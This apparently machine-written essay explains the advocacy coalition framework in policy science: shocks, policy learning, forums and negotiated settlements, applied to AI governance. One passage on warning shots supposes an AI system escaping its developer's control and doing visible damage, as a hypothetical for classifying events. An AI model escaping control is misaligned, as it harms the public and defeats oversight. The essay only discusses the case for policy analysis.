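# Major policy change without a shock: learning and negotiated agreements in the advocacy coalition framework, and the case of AI governance

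## What is the advocacy coalition framework, and why did it once require a shock for major change?

The advocacy coalition framework is a theory of how public policy changes, or fails to change, over a decade or more. The political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith published it in 1988 to explain stubborn disputes that involve several levels of government and disagreements about both values and technical facts. Their early research dealt mainly with American energy and environmental policy. Other researchers have since applied the framework to steel, drugs, sport, taxation and domestic violence. In *The Advocacy Coalition Framework*, Jenkins-Smith and Weible (2025) present eleven more case studies and propose ways to adapt the framework further.

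For nearly two decades, the framework included the hypothesis that a government programme's fundamentals would not change without a push from something outside the circle of people who fight over it, such as an election or a recession. Many people who want binding rules on advanced AI similarly expect governments to act only after a warning shot, an alarming incident short of catastrophe that makes the danger visible. Sabatier gave up the strict version of the hypothesis in 2007, and the revision he made with a co-author bears on whether AI policy has to wait for such an incident.

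### Subsystems, coalitions and beliefs

Modern policy is so technically and legally complex that few people influence it without specialising. Sabatier and Weible (2007), in *Theories of the Policy Process*, use the term policy subsystem for the people and organisations that regularly try to influence policy on one subject in one territory. Their usual example is California water policy. Its participants include legislators, agency officials and lobbyists, as well as scientists and journalists who specialise in water and judges who regularly intervene. The federal district court in Fresno, for example, protected the water rights of San Joaquin Valley farmers.

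To judge whether a subsystem is mature, Sabatier and Weible look for participants who have long seen themselves as a community with shared expertise, and for agencies, interest groups and research institutes that have long had units working on the subject. California water policy easily meets these criteria. Putah Creek, a much smaller Californian case, was still maturing in 2007 because its interest groups and researchers had been at work for only five to eight years. To find the boundary between subsystems, Sabatier and Weible advise researchers to follow the institutions that structure the interaction. For instance, American car pollution counts as a separate subsystem from air pollution in general because it has its own title in the Clean Air Act, its own large offices in the federal and Californian agencies, and its own lobbyists and scientists.

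Participants in a subsystem form advocacy coalitions, groups of people who share certain basic beliefs about the policy field and coordinate their actions to some real degree. They may follow a joint plan, or each group may only watch what its allies do and adjust. Suppose, to simplify a messier dispute, that one coalition in California wants the rivers to supply farms and cities with as much water as engineering allows, while another wants to leave more of it in the rivers for the fish. Each would have its own officials, legislators, scientists and pressure groups. Sabatier and Weible expect two to five coalitions in a typical subsystem, and they assume that one usually dominates, meaning that more of its members hold positions with legal authority to make decisions.

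The beliefs that hold a coalition together come in three tiers, and the framework's explanation of policy change depends largely on the differences between them.

- Deep core beliefs are general convictions about human nature, liberty and equality, or government and markets. People acquire them mostly in childhood and rarely alter them.
- Policy core beliefs are a coalition's basic views on a whole policy field: how serious the problem is and what causes it, whose welfare counts, how far government should act. In the water dispute, the view that the state should guarantee the rivers a minimum flow belongs here. Coalitions form around this tier.
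- Secondary beliefs are narrower views on particular rules, budgets or local causes, such as how much water one pumping station may take in spring. They change more easily, because a narrow question needs less evidence and fewer people have to agree.

Deep core beliefs do not fully determine policy core beliefs. Sabatier and Weible give the example of conservatives who generally prefer markets but accept a good deal of government intervention against water pollution, because they recognise that markets fail there.

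Policy brokers care less about winning than about keeping the conflict within tolerable limits and finding a workable compromise between the coalitions. Weible and Nohrstedt (2012), in *The advocacy coalition framework*, add that brokers can be identified only by observation, because the role is not tied to a job in any particular organisation.

Coalitions try to turn their beliefs into law, so researchers can sort policies by the same tiers. A major policy change alters the policy core of a government programme, while a minor one alters only secondary matters. California would make a major change if it moved from supplying as much water as possible to guaranteeing the rivers a share. A new pumping schedule under the old purpose would be minor, even if it cost some farmers a lot of money.

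### Why the policy core was not supposed to move from within

The original argument starts from psychology. People have limited capacity to process information, so they filter it through their existing beliefs, accepting what fits and finding fault with what does not. If a study showed salmon numbers falling, the river coalition would take it as proof that the pumps kill fish, while the supply coalition would question the sampling method or blame the fishing fleet. The same evidence can leave both sides more certain of their views, and each side suspects the other of arguing in bad faith.

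Sabatier and Weible add a finding from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make choices, that people give losses more weight than gains. Participants in a long dispute therefore remember their defeats better than their victories. Filtered evidence and remembered defeats together produce the devil shift, the tendency to see opponents as less trustworthy, more malicious and more powerful than they probably are. People who see their opponents this way draw closer to their allies and have less to do with the other side, so they meet even less of the evidence that might change their minds.

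Coalitions can still change their secondary beliefs under these conditions. One of the framework's hypotheses is that a coalition will give up secondary points before it admits a weakness in its policy core, so a minor concession can protect the core. The supply coalition might accept a pause in pumping during the salmon run and still believe that rivers exist to supply people. Sabatier and Weible think it "exceedingly unlikely" that a coalition will change its policy core of its own accord.

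Two sentences later they write that major change from within the subsystem is "impossible", and that it must therefore come from outside. This is a large step, because even if no coalition ever changed its mind, the minority might still win by raising money, recruiting supporters and persuading the public. The framework's answer depends on resources, of which Sabatier and Weible list six: legal authority, public opinion, information, supporters ready to mobilise, money and skilful leadership. The dominant coalition has the advantage in legal authority, the most direct of these, and a weaker coalition will seldom overtake it while conditions stay as they are. This makes change from within slow and rare but not impossible, which left room for the later revision of the theory.

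From this reasoning came the hypothesis in the 1999 version of the framework. Significant disturbances from outside the subsystem are a necessary but not sufficient cause of change in the policy core of a government programme. The text names four kinds of disturbance:

- changes in social and economic conditions, such as a recession;
- changes in public opinion;
- changes in the coalition that governs the whole political system, as after an election;
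- policy decisions in other subsystems.

Sabatier and Weible also mention disasters elsewhere. Their example of a shock is the Iranian revolution of 1979, which nobody in the car-pollution subsystem could control. It affected American policy on car pollution through an oil embargo and the election of Ronald Reagan.

An external event can redistribute resources, or open and close the places where decisions happen, so that a minority coalition displaces the dominant one. It can also lead the dominant coalition to revise part of its own policy core, as when supporters of strict pollution controls reconsider the costs to industry during a recession. Both effects depend on someone using the opening, which is why the hypothesis includes the words "not sufficient". Nohrstedt (2005), who studied Swedish nuclear policy after the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in the United States,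 accepted the importance of external events but argued that researchers still had to find out what individual participants do between the event and the decision.

Learning played a smaller part in this scheme. Policy-oriented learning means lasting changes in thinking or intentions about policy goals that come from experience or new information. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith tied it to secondary beliefs, and therefore to minor change. They expected it to take ten years or more, whereas an external event could shift policy core beliefs quickly. On the 1999 account, a coalition could learn a great deal about salmon, pumps and irrigation without bringing about a major change in water policy.

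### What changed in 2007

By the mid-2000s, the strict hypothesis did not fit two kinds of case well. In the first, a disaster happened inside the subsystem. Companies and regulators in the petroleum subsystem, for example, contributed heavily to the 1969 oil spill off Santa Barbara, California. In the second, no disaster seemed to explain the outcome. At Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada, coalitions that had fought over land development for decades reached an agreement in the 1980s that departed substantially from the status quo. European critics had also complained that the theory assumed American interest-group politics and explained little about countries where the main parties routinely negotiate a consensus.

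Sabatier and Weible responded by adding two routes to major change. One is an internal shock, or internal event, which is a crisis, failure or scandal that arises inside the subsystem. Like an external event, it draws public attention and can shift money and support towards a minority coalition. It is also more direct evidence against the current policy. Members of the minority see their view of the problem confirmed, while members of the dominant coalition begin to doubt theirs. For example, the collapse of a fish population after years of heavy pumping is much stronger evidence against the supply coalition's view of rivers than a recession is. Weible and Nohrstedt add that participants assign blame more readily after an internal event.

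The other new route is a negotiated agreement between coalitions that previously fought each other. It usually requires a hurting stalemate, a deadlock that every side finds unacceptable and none can end by winning.

In the body of their 2007 chapter revising the framework, Sabatier and Weible repeat the old view that technical information may change secondary beliefs but not the policy core. Yet their conclusion lists learning as one of four paths to major change, alongside external shocks, internal shocks and the hurting stalemate, and they give no separate argument for adding it. They may have added it partly because they built the negotiation path by combining their older hypotheses about learning between coalitions with research on mediation, which made learning part of how coalitions reach agreement. The chapter does not settle whether learning alone can also produce major change.

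The 2007 chapter also lacked a new formal hypothesis to cover the longer list, so Weible and Nohrstedt supplied one. In their version, at least one of four routes is necessary, but not sufficient, for change in the policy core of a programme: a significant external event, a significant internal event, policy-oriented learning, or a negotiated agreement. No single route is necessary any longer.

According to a separate hypothesis, the policy core of a programme will not change significantly while the coalition that set it up remains in power in that jurisdiction, except when a higher jurisdiction imposes the change. If Congress overrode California's water law, the policy core there could change even though the state's dominant coalition had kept its majority and its beliefs. A federal law that displaced state laws on AI would work in the same way.

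The broader hypothesis is more plausible than the old one but harder to test. A single clear case of major change without an external event would have refuted the 1999 version. To refute the current one, a researcher would need a case of major change in which nothing significant happened inside or outside the subsystem, nobody learned anything important, and nobody negotiated an agreement, which is hard to imagine over ten years. In a critical review, *The advocacy coalition framework*, Dowding calls the framework largely descriptive and its hypotheses mostly rather trivial, with little empirical confirmation. Koebele, Nohrstedt and Weible, who are among the framework's leading users, concede part of this when they describe most studies of policy change as single cases that confirm one or more of the four routes. The hypothesis is best read as a list of places to look for causes. It does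 not estimate how often each route leads to major change, which would require a count of cases.

### Shocks, disasters and warning shots

In the advocacy coalition framework, elections and swings in public opinion count as external shocks, so the old hypothesis never claimed that major policy change requires a disaster. It was easier to satisfy than the word "shock" suggests, because any ten years in a democracy will include at least one election and probably an economic downturn. Whether such events satisfy the hypothesis depends on what counts as "significant", which the hypothesis does not define. The Santa Barbara spill, by contrast, was a disaster but not an external event, so it could not have satisfied the hypothesis as strictly worded in 1999.

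Whether an event is external or internal depends on the subsystem's boundaries of subject and territory. Weible and Nohrstedt define external events as those that occur outside the subsystem's territory, its subject, or both, and that its participants can do little to control. Internal events occur inside the territory "and/or" the subject. Read literally, the two definitions overlap. Three Mile Island fits both for Sweden's nuclear power subsystem, because the accident concerned nuclear power but happened in the United States. Nohrstedt treated it as external. He and Weible later softened the dichotomy in *The Logic of Policy Change after Crisis* (2010), which describes crises by how near they are to a subsystem in policy and geography.

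By these definitions, a warning shot is normally an internal event, though this is an inference, since the definitions come from disputes about water, oil and nuclear power. Suppose an AI system built by an American company escapes the company's control and does visible damage in the United States. This is internal to American AI policy because it concerns AI, it happens on American territory, and a regular participant in American AI policy helped cause it, as the oil companies did at Santa Barbara. For British or Japanese AI policymakers, the same incident happens abroad, so their position is closer to that of the Swedes after Three Mile Island. Other cases are less clear. If criminals used an ordinary chatbot to plan an attack on a hospital, the event would concern cybersecurity and policing as much as AI. An incident can also cause external events, such as a change in national opinion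 or in the result of an election.

The classification matters because an internal event counts against whichever coalition's policy is in force. AI policy can be roughly divided between a strict-rules coalition, whose members want binding rules on the most capable systems, and a light-rules coalition, whose members want few or none, though some AI companies fall between them. Where the light-rules coalition has been setting policy, a warning shot should make its members doubt their policy core beliefs and make their opponents more confident in theirs. If strict rules were already in force, the same incident might embarrass the people who wrote them.

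Even then, the doubt may not lead to major change. Capano, Mastroianni and Profeti (2026) note in a systematic review of research on crises and policy that a crisis can also end in no change, symbolic gestures, or a stronger status quo.

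## When do opposing coalitions learn from each other?

Coalitions can learn from each other without a crisis, but they have to get past the filtering of information and mutual suspicion that keep them apart. Policy-oriented learning can come from experience, as when a regulator watches a rule fail for ten years, or from new information, as when a lobbyist reads a report. Switching sides because of a party instruction or a lost election doesn't count as learning, because the switch doesn't come from new understanding. The lesson does not have to be correct. Plümer notes in *When does policy learning lead to policy change*, a review of three decades of research on the subject, that policymakers sometimes draw the wrong conclusion from new information.

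### Learning from allies and learning from opponents

Learning within a coalition helps its members pursue an aim they already share. For example, the supply coalition in the Californian water dispute might discover that pumping at night kills fewer young salmon, and change its schedule to avoid intervention by regulators. Learning across coalitions happens when information moves members of one coalition towards a belief that only their opponents had held. This would happen if the supply coalition's engineers came to accept that the pumps rather than the fishing fleet were shrinking the salmon run. Only learning across coalitions narrows the dispute, and the framework's hypotheses on learning mostly concern it.

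In *The conditions for policy-oriented learning*, Gronow, Satoh and Ylä-Anttila observe that earlier studies tended to ignore which coalition each speaker belonged to, and so mixed the effects of talking to allies with the effects of talking to opponents. They propose using two rounds of data on Finnish climate policy to check whether the beliefs of each pair of organisations that exchange information have moved closer together or further apart. They expect the result to depend on the sender's scientific reputation and the receiver's ability to resist.

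New information can also leave people more certain of what they already believed. Weible, Olofsson and Heikkila studied oil and gas development in Colorado and found mostly this kind of reinforcement, with few changes of belief, according to Plümer. Scholars disagree about whether reinforcement counts as learning. Nowlin (2021), in *Policy Learning and Information Processing*, counts a change as learning only when beliefs move in the direction of the information. By this rule, an advocate for the rivers has learned something if she grows more confident after a study shows that pumps kill fish, but not if she grows more confident after a study shows that they don't.

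### Conflict that is neither too mild nor too bitter

Sabatier and his colleagues expected opposing coalitions to learn most from each other when there is an intermediate level of informed conflict between them. If little is at stake, neither side has much reason to pay experts to examine the other's claims. If each side is defending its policy core, its members will treat an unwelcome finding as an attack and look for faults in it.

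The hypothesis, as Sabatier and Weible list it, has two conditions. Each coalition must have the technical resources to take part in the debate, because a coalition without experts can only accept or reject what its opponents' experts tell it. The conflict must also threaten the policy core of at most one side. Suppose the river coalition wants a guaranteed minimum flow, which is part of its policy core, and the supply coalition could provide it by changing its spring pumping schedule. The supply coalition can then consider the evidence on spring flows without giving up its view of what rivers are for. If the river coalition instead demands an end to large-scale pumping, both policy cores are at stake and the same evidence will probably persuade nobody.

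Lange (2016) tested this hypothesis in a University of Washington master's thesis, *Policy-Oriented Learning Among National Forest Stakeholders in the Pacific Northwest*. She studied the Northwest Forest Plan, which the Clinton administration adopted in 1994 to end a bitter fight over logging in old forests. The plan covered more than 20 million acres of federal land and shifted the main purpose of management from supplying timber steadily to conserving species. Lange interviewed 20 people who had been involved since at least the late 1980s. She sorted them into a coalition concerned with timber, another with preserving forests, and a third that wanted scientists and forest managers to decide.

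Sixteen of the 20 had revised at least one belief. About a third had revised a policy core belief and at least 70% a secondary one, which is roughly what the framework's division of beliefs would suggest. Half of the preservationists had revised a policy core belief, often towards the view of their old opponents. One who had wanted to ban all commercial logging on national forests now favoured felling trees to thin overgrown plantations. All five members of the timber coalition had also revised secondary beliefs, but only to conclude that the forests, the rural towns or the Forest Service had got worse. Four of them said that 20 years of experience had confirmed their opposition to the plan.

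Three preservationists attributed their change of mind to the end of the conflict. The man who now accepted thinning said he felt able to hold this opinion only "after the roar of the chainsaws had quieted". Another said he had needed years of working with the Forest Service before he trusted it to do restoration properly. After the plan secured what the preservationists cared about most, some of them became willing to consider evidence in favour of cutting trees. The timber coalition's policy core was still under threat, because timber sales never reached the amount the plan had predicted.

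This fits the idea that a threatened policy core prevents learning, but it is weak support for the hypothesis as a whole. Lange studied one subsystem and did not compare levels of conflict. Her sample was small and not random, and she relied on people's memories of what they had believed two decades earlier. The order of events also counts against the hope that learning will produce major policy change, because the major change came first, by presidential initiative, and the winning side did much of its learning afterwards.

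Strong emotion can close people's minds, but anxiety about disastrous consequences of a policy can also increase learning, according to a 2024 study by Lablih, Bundi and Portmann that Plümer cites. The effect may depend on what people fear, since worrying about a bad outcome gives them a reason to look for information and worrying that their side will lose gives them a reason to avoid it.

### Numbers and theory that both sides accept

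Another of the framework's hypotheses is that opposing coalitions learn more from each other about problems for which accepted quantitative data and theory exist. If both coalitions accept the method for counting salmon, neither can easily dismiss a count it dislikes. Each side can more easily interpret the data to fit its own view when they are mostly qualitative and subjective.

In Lange's study of the Northwest Forest Plan, only four of 20 interviewees named research as an influence on their beliefs, although government scientists had monitored the forests closely and published a great deal. Eleven named their own observations of the forests and nearby towns, and five named the experience of putting a management plan into practice. One participant from the timber coalition, for instance, had spent nearly 20 years managing private timberland under a plan to protect wildlife. He came to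 think about whole landscapes instead of single stands of trees, which was a central idea of the 1994 plan that had worried him.

Lange suggests several reasons why the research had so little influence. Some of it never reached the people concerned, and one timber representative complained that nobody had quantified the plan's results, although government scientists had. People also interpreted research in ways that suited them. Many of the disputes were about what forests are for, which no measurement could settle.

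Leach, Weible and colleagues (2014), in *Fostering Learning through Collaboration*, surveyed 121 participants in ten American partnerships on marine aquaculture, the farming of fish and shellfish in the sea. The industry was growing quickly and facing strong opposition, and the partnerships brought together people with very different views to deal with it. Between 56% and 87% of the participants had learned something, either by acquiring knowledge or by changing a belief. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people gained more knowledge when the available science was uncertain and when they had less technical competence.

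A simple explanation for this is that people who know little have more to find out, especially in a field where scientists are still producing new results. The finding need not contradict the hypothesis about accepted data, or the condition that each side needs technical resources, because a fish farmer may learn a great deal about sea lice without coming closer to an environmental group's views. But Leach and colleagues also found that the new knowledge made participants more likely to change their opinions on scientific or policy questions, which goes against the idea that information mainly hardens existing views.

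Vince (2010), in *Learning and Belief Change in a Collaborative Policy Subsystem*, worked with the same research team on nine such partnerships. He modeled general learning and belief change separately and found that their causes differed. Only a perceived stalemate in the dispute and good facilitation of the meetings strongly influenced both. A conference can therefore inform everyone who attends without changing the divisions between them.

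### Why agreement on method has to come first

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, helps explain why accepted methods matter. Suppose the two water coalitions disagree about whether the pumps will wipe out the salmon run within 20 years. The supply coalition puts the probability at 2%, and the river coalition puts it at 50%. A laboratory then reports a result that is five times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not.

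The rule is easiest to apply to odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each side multiplies its odds by five:

- The river coalition moves from odds of 50 to 50 to odds of 250 to 50, or about 83%.
- The supply coalition moves from odds of 2 to 98 to odds of 10 to 98, or about 9%.

Both sides learned from the result and gave it the same weight, yet the gap between them grew from 48 percentage points to 74. Someone who surveyed the two coalitions before and after the report might conclude that it had polarised them. If three independent studies of the same strength all point to the danger, each side multiplies its original odds by 125, which brings the supply coalition to about 72% and the river coalition to about 99%. Evidence that both sides accept can bring them closer together, but one finding may not be enough.

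If members of the supply coalition believe the laboratory would have reported the same result whether or not the salmon were in danger, they give the evidence no weight. They multiply their odds by one and stay at 2%, no matter how many such studies there are.

Reasonable, honest people can reach this position. Suppose an unbiased laboratory would report an alarming result half of the time if the danger were real and a tenth of the time if it were not, which gives the factor of five. The river coalition runs the laboratory, and the supply coalition thinks there is an 80% chance that the staff would report an alarming result whatever they found. One alarming report then raises the supply coalition's estimate of the probability of danger from 2% to only 2.2%. After three such reports, its estimate is still about 2%, but it is now more than 99% sure that the staff are biased, because it would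 expect a biased laboratory to report alarming results every time. More evidence from a source that one side distrusts can therefore deepen the distrust without resolving the disagreement.

For this reason the coalitions need to agree on method before they see any results. Once a result is out, each side knows how much weight it would like that result to have. Before then, experts from both sides can settle how many fish to tag, who will count them, and which count would point to the danger. In the example, they would be agreeing on the factor of five, but they do not have to agree beforehand on how likely the danger is.

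How firmly people hold an estimate also matters. In later work that Plümer summarises, Nowlin separates the content of a belief from the certainty with which a person holds it. Suppose two officials both think the pumps kill 2% of the young salmon that pass them. One has tracked 50 fish, of which one died, and the other has tracked 1,000, of which 20 died. A new study tracks 50 fish and finds that five died. If both officials add the new fish to their own, the first official's estimate rises to 6% and the second's to about 2.4%, because the second started with much more data.

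Nowlin describes the framework's policy core beliefs as strong but often held with some uncertainty, which gives them a medium chance of changing. Secondary beliefs are held with more uncertainty and change more easily. This makes a change in the policy core less exceptional than Sabatier and Weible thought in 2007. It also suggests that a joint study will achieve the most on questions where opponents are privately unsure, even if they sound certain in public.

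### Natural systems and social ones

Sabatier and his colleagues thought that opponents would learn more from each other about natural systems than about purely social or political ones, for two reasons. First, many of the important variables in a natural system do not act strategically. Salmon do not change their route to get around a fisheries plan, whereas companies and voters react to a policy and to forecasts about it. Second, researchers can more easily run controlled experiments in natural systems, for example by closing one channel of a river and leaving another open.

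Neither Lange's interviews nor the survey by Leach and colleagues can test whether learning is easier on natural subjects than on social ones, because forests and fish farms are both natural subjects. Plümer lists studies that found changed beliefs on pensions and during the European financial crisis, which suggests that learning does not require a natural subject. These studies do not show that learning is equally easy on social subjects.

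The Northwest Forest Plan illustrates a practical limit on the advantage of natural systems, because a social system, made up of the Forest Service and its critics, had to run the experiments on the forest. The plan's designers set aside ten areas, totaling more than 1.5 million acres, where managers were to test new methods and revise the plan based on the results. The managers never fully carried out these trials, which Lange thinks may have deprived the people who most valued science of a chance to learn. One of the designers told her that he had not foreseen how differently local offices would apply the plan, depending on how closely activists watched them.

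### The professional forum

Sabatier and his colleagues expected professional forums to help rival coalitions learn from each other if the forums were prestigious enough that experts from different coalitions felt they had to take part, and if professional norms governed the discussion. An expert can ignore a critic's data in a newspaper article, but in such a forum she has to answer them in front of colleagues, and she risks her reputation if she has no answer.

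Sabatier and Weible describe the design in some detail, and much of it addresses the distrust that makes people give evidence no weight:

- The organisers should invite every important group, including those they find difficult. In the United States, a group left outside can usually go to a court or a legislator and undo the work.
- A neutral person whom both sides respect should take the chair and remind participants of professional norms.
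- Members of different coalitions should share the cost. Government money alone does not make a forum neutral, because Sabatier and Weible assume that most agencies belong to a coalition.
- The same people should meet at least half a dozen times over a year or so. Trust attaches to particular persons, so it disappears when an organisation sends somebody new each time.
- A substantial part of the dispute must be about facts, mainly how serious the problem is and what causes it. Sabatier and Weible give abortion as an example of a mostly moral dispute that is not ripe for this treatment.
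- Participants should report regularly to the groups they represent. Otherwise the experts may reach a conclusion that their own side will reject.

Sabatier and Matthew Zafonte presented the basic argument for such forums in 1995 and 1997. Around 1999 or 2000, Sabatier found very similar advice in the literature on mediation. He and Weible call this a parallel discovery. This agreement lends the advice some support, but both groups of writers started from similar assumptions, that people filter information and distrust opponents, so they were likely to reach similar remedies.

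Leach and colleagues found that participants in the aquaculture partnerships gained more knowledge where the procedures were fair, the other participants trustworthy and the membership diverse. Vince found that the presence of critics of aquaculture also went with more general learning, which supports the advice to invite difficult groups. These partnerships bring together companies, officials and campaigners as well as scientists, so they are not quite professional forums. The results are also correlations. People who learn something useful from their opponents may think better of the procedure afterwards, so the perceived fairness may partly be an effect of the learning.

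A prestigious team of scientists from several disciplines drew up the Northwest Forest Plan in three months of meetings that were closed to rival coalitions. Members of the timber coalition complained to Lange that the team had used none of their ideas and had given them no way to object. Some members of the scientific coalition were also unhappy, because the team had not included the planners who would have to implement the plan. Lange suggests that the closed process helps explain why so many people on the timber side grew more opposed to the plan over time. The team may have applied professional norms scrupulously, but nobody the timber coalition trusted was there to confirm it.

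A forum can also make a source more believable over time. In the example of the distrusted laboratory, the supply coalition would learn from a single reassuring report that the staff do not always report danger. Coalitions are much more likely to believe bad news from a laboratory that they both fund and that has published results inconvenient to each of them.

### Persuading the people in between

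Technical information may affect policy even when opposing coalitions do not change their views, because it can change the views of policy brokers. This is the most modest of the framework's hypotheses on learning and perhaps the most useful. Brokers have little stake in either side's victory, so a finding does not threaten their beliefs as it does those of coalition members. They may also be able to influence the decision.

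The earlier arithmetic gives another reason. Suppose a broker thinks there is a 20% chance the pumps will wipe out the salmon. The finding that moves the supply coalition from 2% to 9% would move the broker to about 56%. The same evidence changes estimates near the middle by more percentage points than estimates near 0% or 100%. A study that fails to persuade the opposing coalitions can therefore still convince the official who has to choose between them.

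Sabatier and his colleagues expect this effect "at least in the short run". The losing coalition has not changed its mind and will probably try to reverse the decision when it gets a friendlier minister.

The forest plan shows something similar, though its central figures were not exactly brokers. One scientist told Lange that science had unusual influence over the plan because a judge, whom he named as Dwyer, had given the scientists so much weight. Clinton then convened the scientific team. The timber coalition remained unconvinced, but its consent was not necessary, and the plan was still in force more than 20 years later. This is one illustration. A test would have to measure brokers' beliefs before and after they received the information, separately from the coalitions' beliefs.

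### From a changed mind to a changed law

Even a complete change of mind is only a first step towards policy change. Plümer distinguishes between beliefs, preferences and policy outputs. A belief concerns how things are, for example that a policy has done more harm than expected. A preference concerns what someone wants to happen, such as withdrawing the policy. An output is a new or revised law or programme. Plümer describes four ways the process can end.

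People sometimes change their beliefs about a policy's effects without changing their support for it. Moyson (2017) found this among many of the people he surveyed from more than 50 public and private organisations involved in opening Belgium's rail and electricity markets to competition. Someone might, for instance, accept that a policy was environmentally inefficient but still support it because economic efficiency mattered more to them.

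Similarly, in the salmon example, some members of the supply coalition who now put the danger at 9% might think this a small risk for a reliable water supply and go on pumping as before. Others might think a 9% risk of losing the whole run is far too high. The two coalitions can therefore agree on a policy despite wide disagreement about the probability, and agreeing on the probability may not lead them to the same policy.

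In other cases people change both their beliefs and their preferences, but policy stays the same. Busetti and Righettini found that managers of emergency food stamps in the Italian city of Padua learned lessons during the Covid lockdown, but administrative inertia kept them from applying those lessons. Plümer gives three reasons why this happens. Someone more powerful, such as a court, may block the decision. Officials may lack the staff or tools to carry it out. Governments may also weigh the costs and decide not to act.

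A government can also pass a law that does not match what the law's supporters learned. This is likely if the law results from hard bargaining between parties with unequal resources. Plümer found few clear examples, because researchers rarely record beliefs, preferences and laws separately.

The process is complete when the law reflects what policymakers have learned. Plümer gives an example from her research on German schools. Policymakers had believed that pupils should finish secondary school quickly, but came to believe that pupils needed more time to learn and develop. Most then came to favour nine years of secondary schooling instead of eight, and the government passed a law to make the change.

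None of these examples shows opponents convincing each other through a forum and then changing the policy core of a programme. In several, the people who changed their minds were already in charge of the policy. This is probably not a coincidence, since Busetti and Righettini concluded that learning leads to change more easily when the learners are close to the decision-makers and when someone with political skill promotes the lesson. Ministers may never read the work of an expert forum far from the government, even if it is excellent.

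Another path is slower and less visible. In 1977 the American sociologist Carol Weiss used the word "enlightenment" for the way research gradually changes how policymakers see a problem. On her account, officials seldom apply one study to one decision. Ideas and findings from many studies reach them over the years through advisers, journalists and conferences, until an assumption that once seemed obvious no longer does. Weible and Nohrstedt name her among the writers who inspired the framework, and Sabatier and Weible cite her in support of their estimate of ten years or more.

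The salmon dispute would take a similar amount of time under modest assumptions. If independent researchers produce one finding of the same strength every four years, the supply coalition needs 12 years to go from 2% to about 72%. After eight years it is still below 50%, and an impatient observer might conclude that the research was useless. This assumes that the supply coalition gives every finding its full weight. A coalition that trusts the source only a little would take much longer.

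### The objection that such learning is rare

Critics can object that opposing coalitions rarely change each other's beliefs, and that researchers would have trouble noticing if they did. Some of the support for this objection comes from people who work with the framework. Gronow and colleagues report that many studies conclude that participants seldom change their beliefs and that polarisation is more common than convergence. Weible, a leading scholar of the framework, writes with Gerlak and Heikkila in *Learning About Learning in Contested Policy Contexts* that research with the framework "has stagnated in its empirical and theoretical approaches to learning".

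Learning is hard to measure. Bennett and Howlett warned in 1992 that researchers may infer learning from policy change alone. Researchers who do this cannot then use learning to explain the change. Plümer cites a recent judgement by Zaki that most of the literature still does not clearly separate learning from policy change. Interviews such as Lange's avoid this circularity but depend on memory and candour, and representatives of organisations may hesitate to contradict their long-standing public positions. The hypotheses also concern the conditions under which learning is most likely, so testing them requires comparing more than one case.

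*Emotion and the Advocacy Coalition Framework* (2026) gives another reason to expect little movement. It argues that emotional ties often bring people into a coalition independently of their beliefs, or before their beliefs agree. If so, better evidence may change what a member thinks about salmon without weakening her attachment to her coalition.

The framework's proponents have replied to the objection in several ways. Gerlak and colleagues propose borrowing from other research on learning and conflict. They use 2015 and 2017 surveys of people involved in the Colorado dispute over hydraulic fracturing, a method of extracting oil and gas. Respondents reported how far they had changed or reinforced their beliefs, so hardened views count as a result to explain rather than a failure to find learning. Gronow and colleagues want to measure movement between opponents directly. Both plans suit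 the question better than asking people once what they remember.

The aquaculture study, which Weible also co-authored, is the strongest evidence against the claim that learning is rare, since it found learning among 56% to 87% of participants. However, these figures include gains in knowledge as well as changes of belief, and they do not show how many participants moved towards their opponents on a policy core belief. In Colorado, by contrast, most people became surer of their views. The difference could mean that well-run partnerships produce learning that open political conflict does not, or that people who agree to join a partnership are readier than others to change their minds. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after they joined, along with similar people who never joined.

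## When does a stalemate end in a negotiated settlement?

Opponents can sign an agreement without changing each other's minds if each side expects to do worse by continuing to fight. Sabatier and Weible based the negotiation route to major policy change on this possibility. They took the route's central idea, the hurting stalemate, from research on how wars end.

### When wars are ripe for negotiation

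I. William Zartman, an American scholar of international conflict, first proposed his theory of ripeness in 1985. Most writers on negotiation had concentrated on finding the right terms, such as a midpoint between two positions or an arrangement that left both sides better off. Zartman (2000) argues in *Ripeness* that warring parties ignore even sensible terms until they have run out of ways to get what they want on their own, and then take up proposals that have often been around for years.

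On his account, a conflict is ripe when both parties believe two things. The first is that they are in a mutually hurting stalemate, meaning that they cannot win by escalating and that the deadlock is painful for both, though not necessarily equally or for the same reasons. The second is that there is a way out. Neither side needs to know what the solution will be, but each must believe that a negotiated solution is possible and that the other side is willing to look for it.

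The civil war in El Salvador is one of Zartman's examples. In November 1989 the Farabundo Martí National Liberation Front, a left-wing guerrilla movement, launched the largest offensive of the war. Its fighters entered the main cities, including the capital, but could not dislodge the government or set off a popular uprising. The country's elites saw that the army could neither protect them nor crush the rebels. Alvaro de Soto, who mediated for the United Nations, thought serious negotiation became possible at this point. Both sides had learned that they could not win, and learning this did not require them to agree on the issues they were fighting over.

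Zartman holds that parties are in a hurting stalemate if they believe they are stuck, even on flimsy evidence, but not if they still expect to win, whatever a mediator thinks. Casualties and other hard evidence make the belief that they are stuck more likely but cannot replace it. The pain may also lie in the future. In South Africa between 1990 and 1994, both sides negotiated because they foresaw a catastrophe, not because of the casualties so far. A recent or approaching disaster helps by serving as a lesson or a deadline, but Zartman does not consider it necessary for a stalemate, so his theory allows for settlements without a shock.

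Pain can also make people fight harder. They usually try again before giving up, they come to think worse of an opponent who hurts them, and committed believers may take suffering as a reason to keep fighting. When Iran held American hostages in 1979 and 1980, the American government expected pressure to produce a deal. On one interpretation that Zartman reports, Iran's leaders saw that pressure as proof that the United States had not admitted its wrongs. Something similar probably happens in policy disputes, because the devil shift encourages a coalition to see its opponents' latest lawsuit as malice rather than as a sign that neither side can win.

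Zartman claims only that ripeness is necessary for serious negotiations to begin. Zartman (2007), in *Negotiation and Conflict Management*, describes the stalemate as the push into talks and the way out as the pull towards a solution. To reach an agreement, the parties must also turn the way out into a formula that attracts both of them, while the pressure of the stalemate continues.

### From wars to policy disputes

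Sabatier and Weible cite Zartman for the hurting stalemate, which they call the basic precondition of successful negotiation. Zartman used the idea to explain why talks start, but they want it to explain why coalitions that have fought for decades reach agreements that change the policy core.

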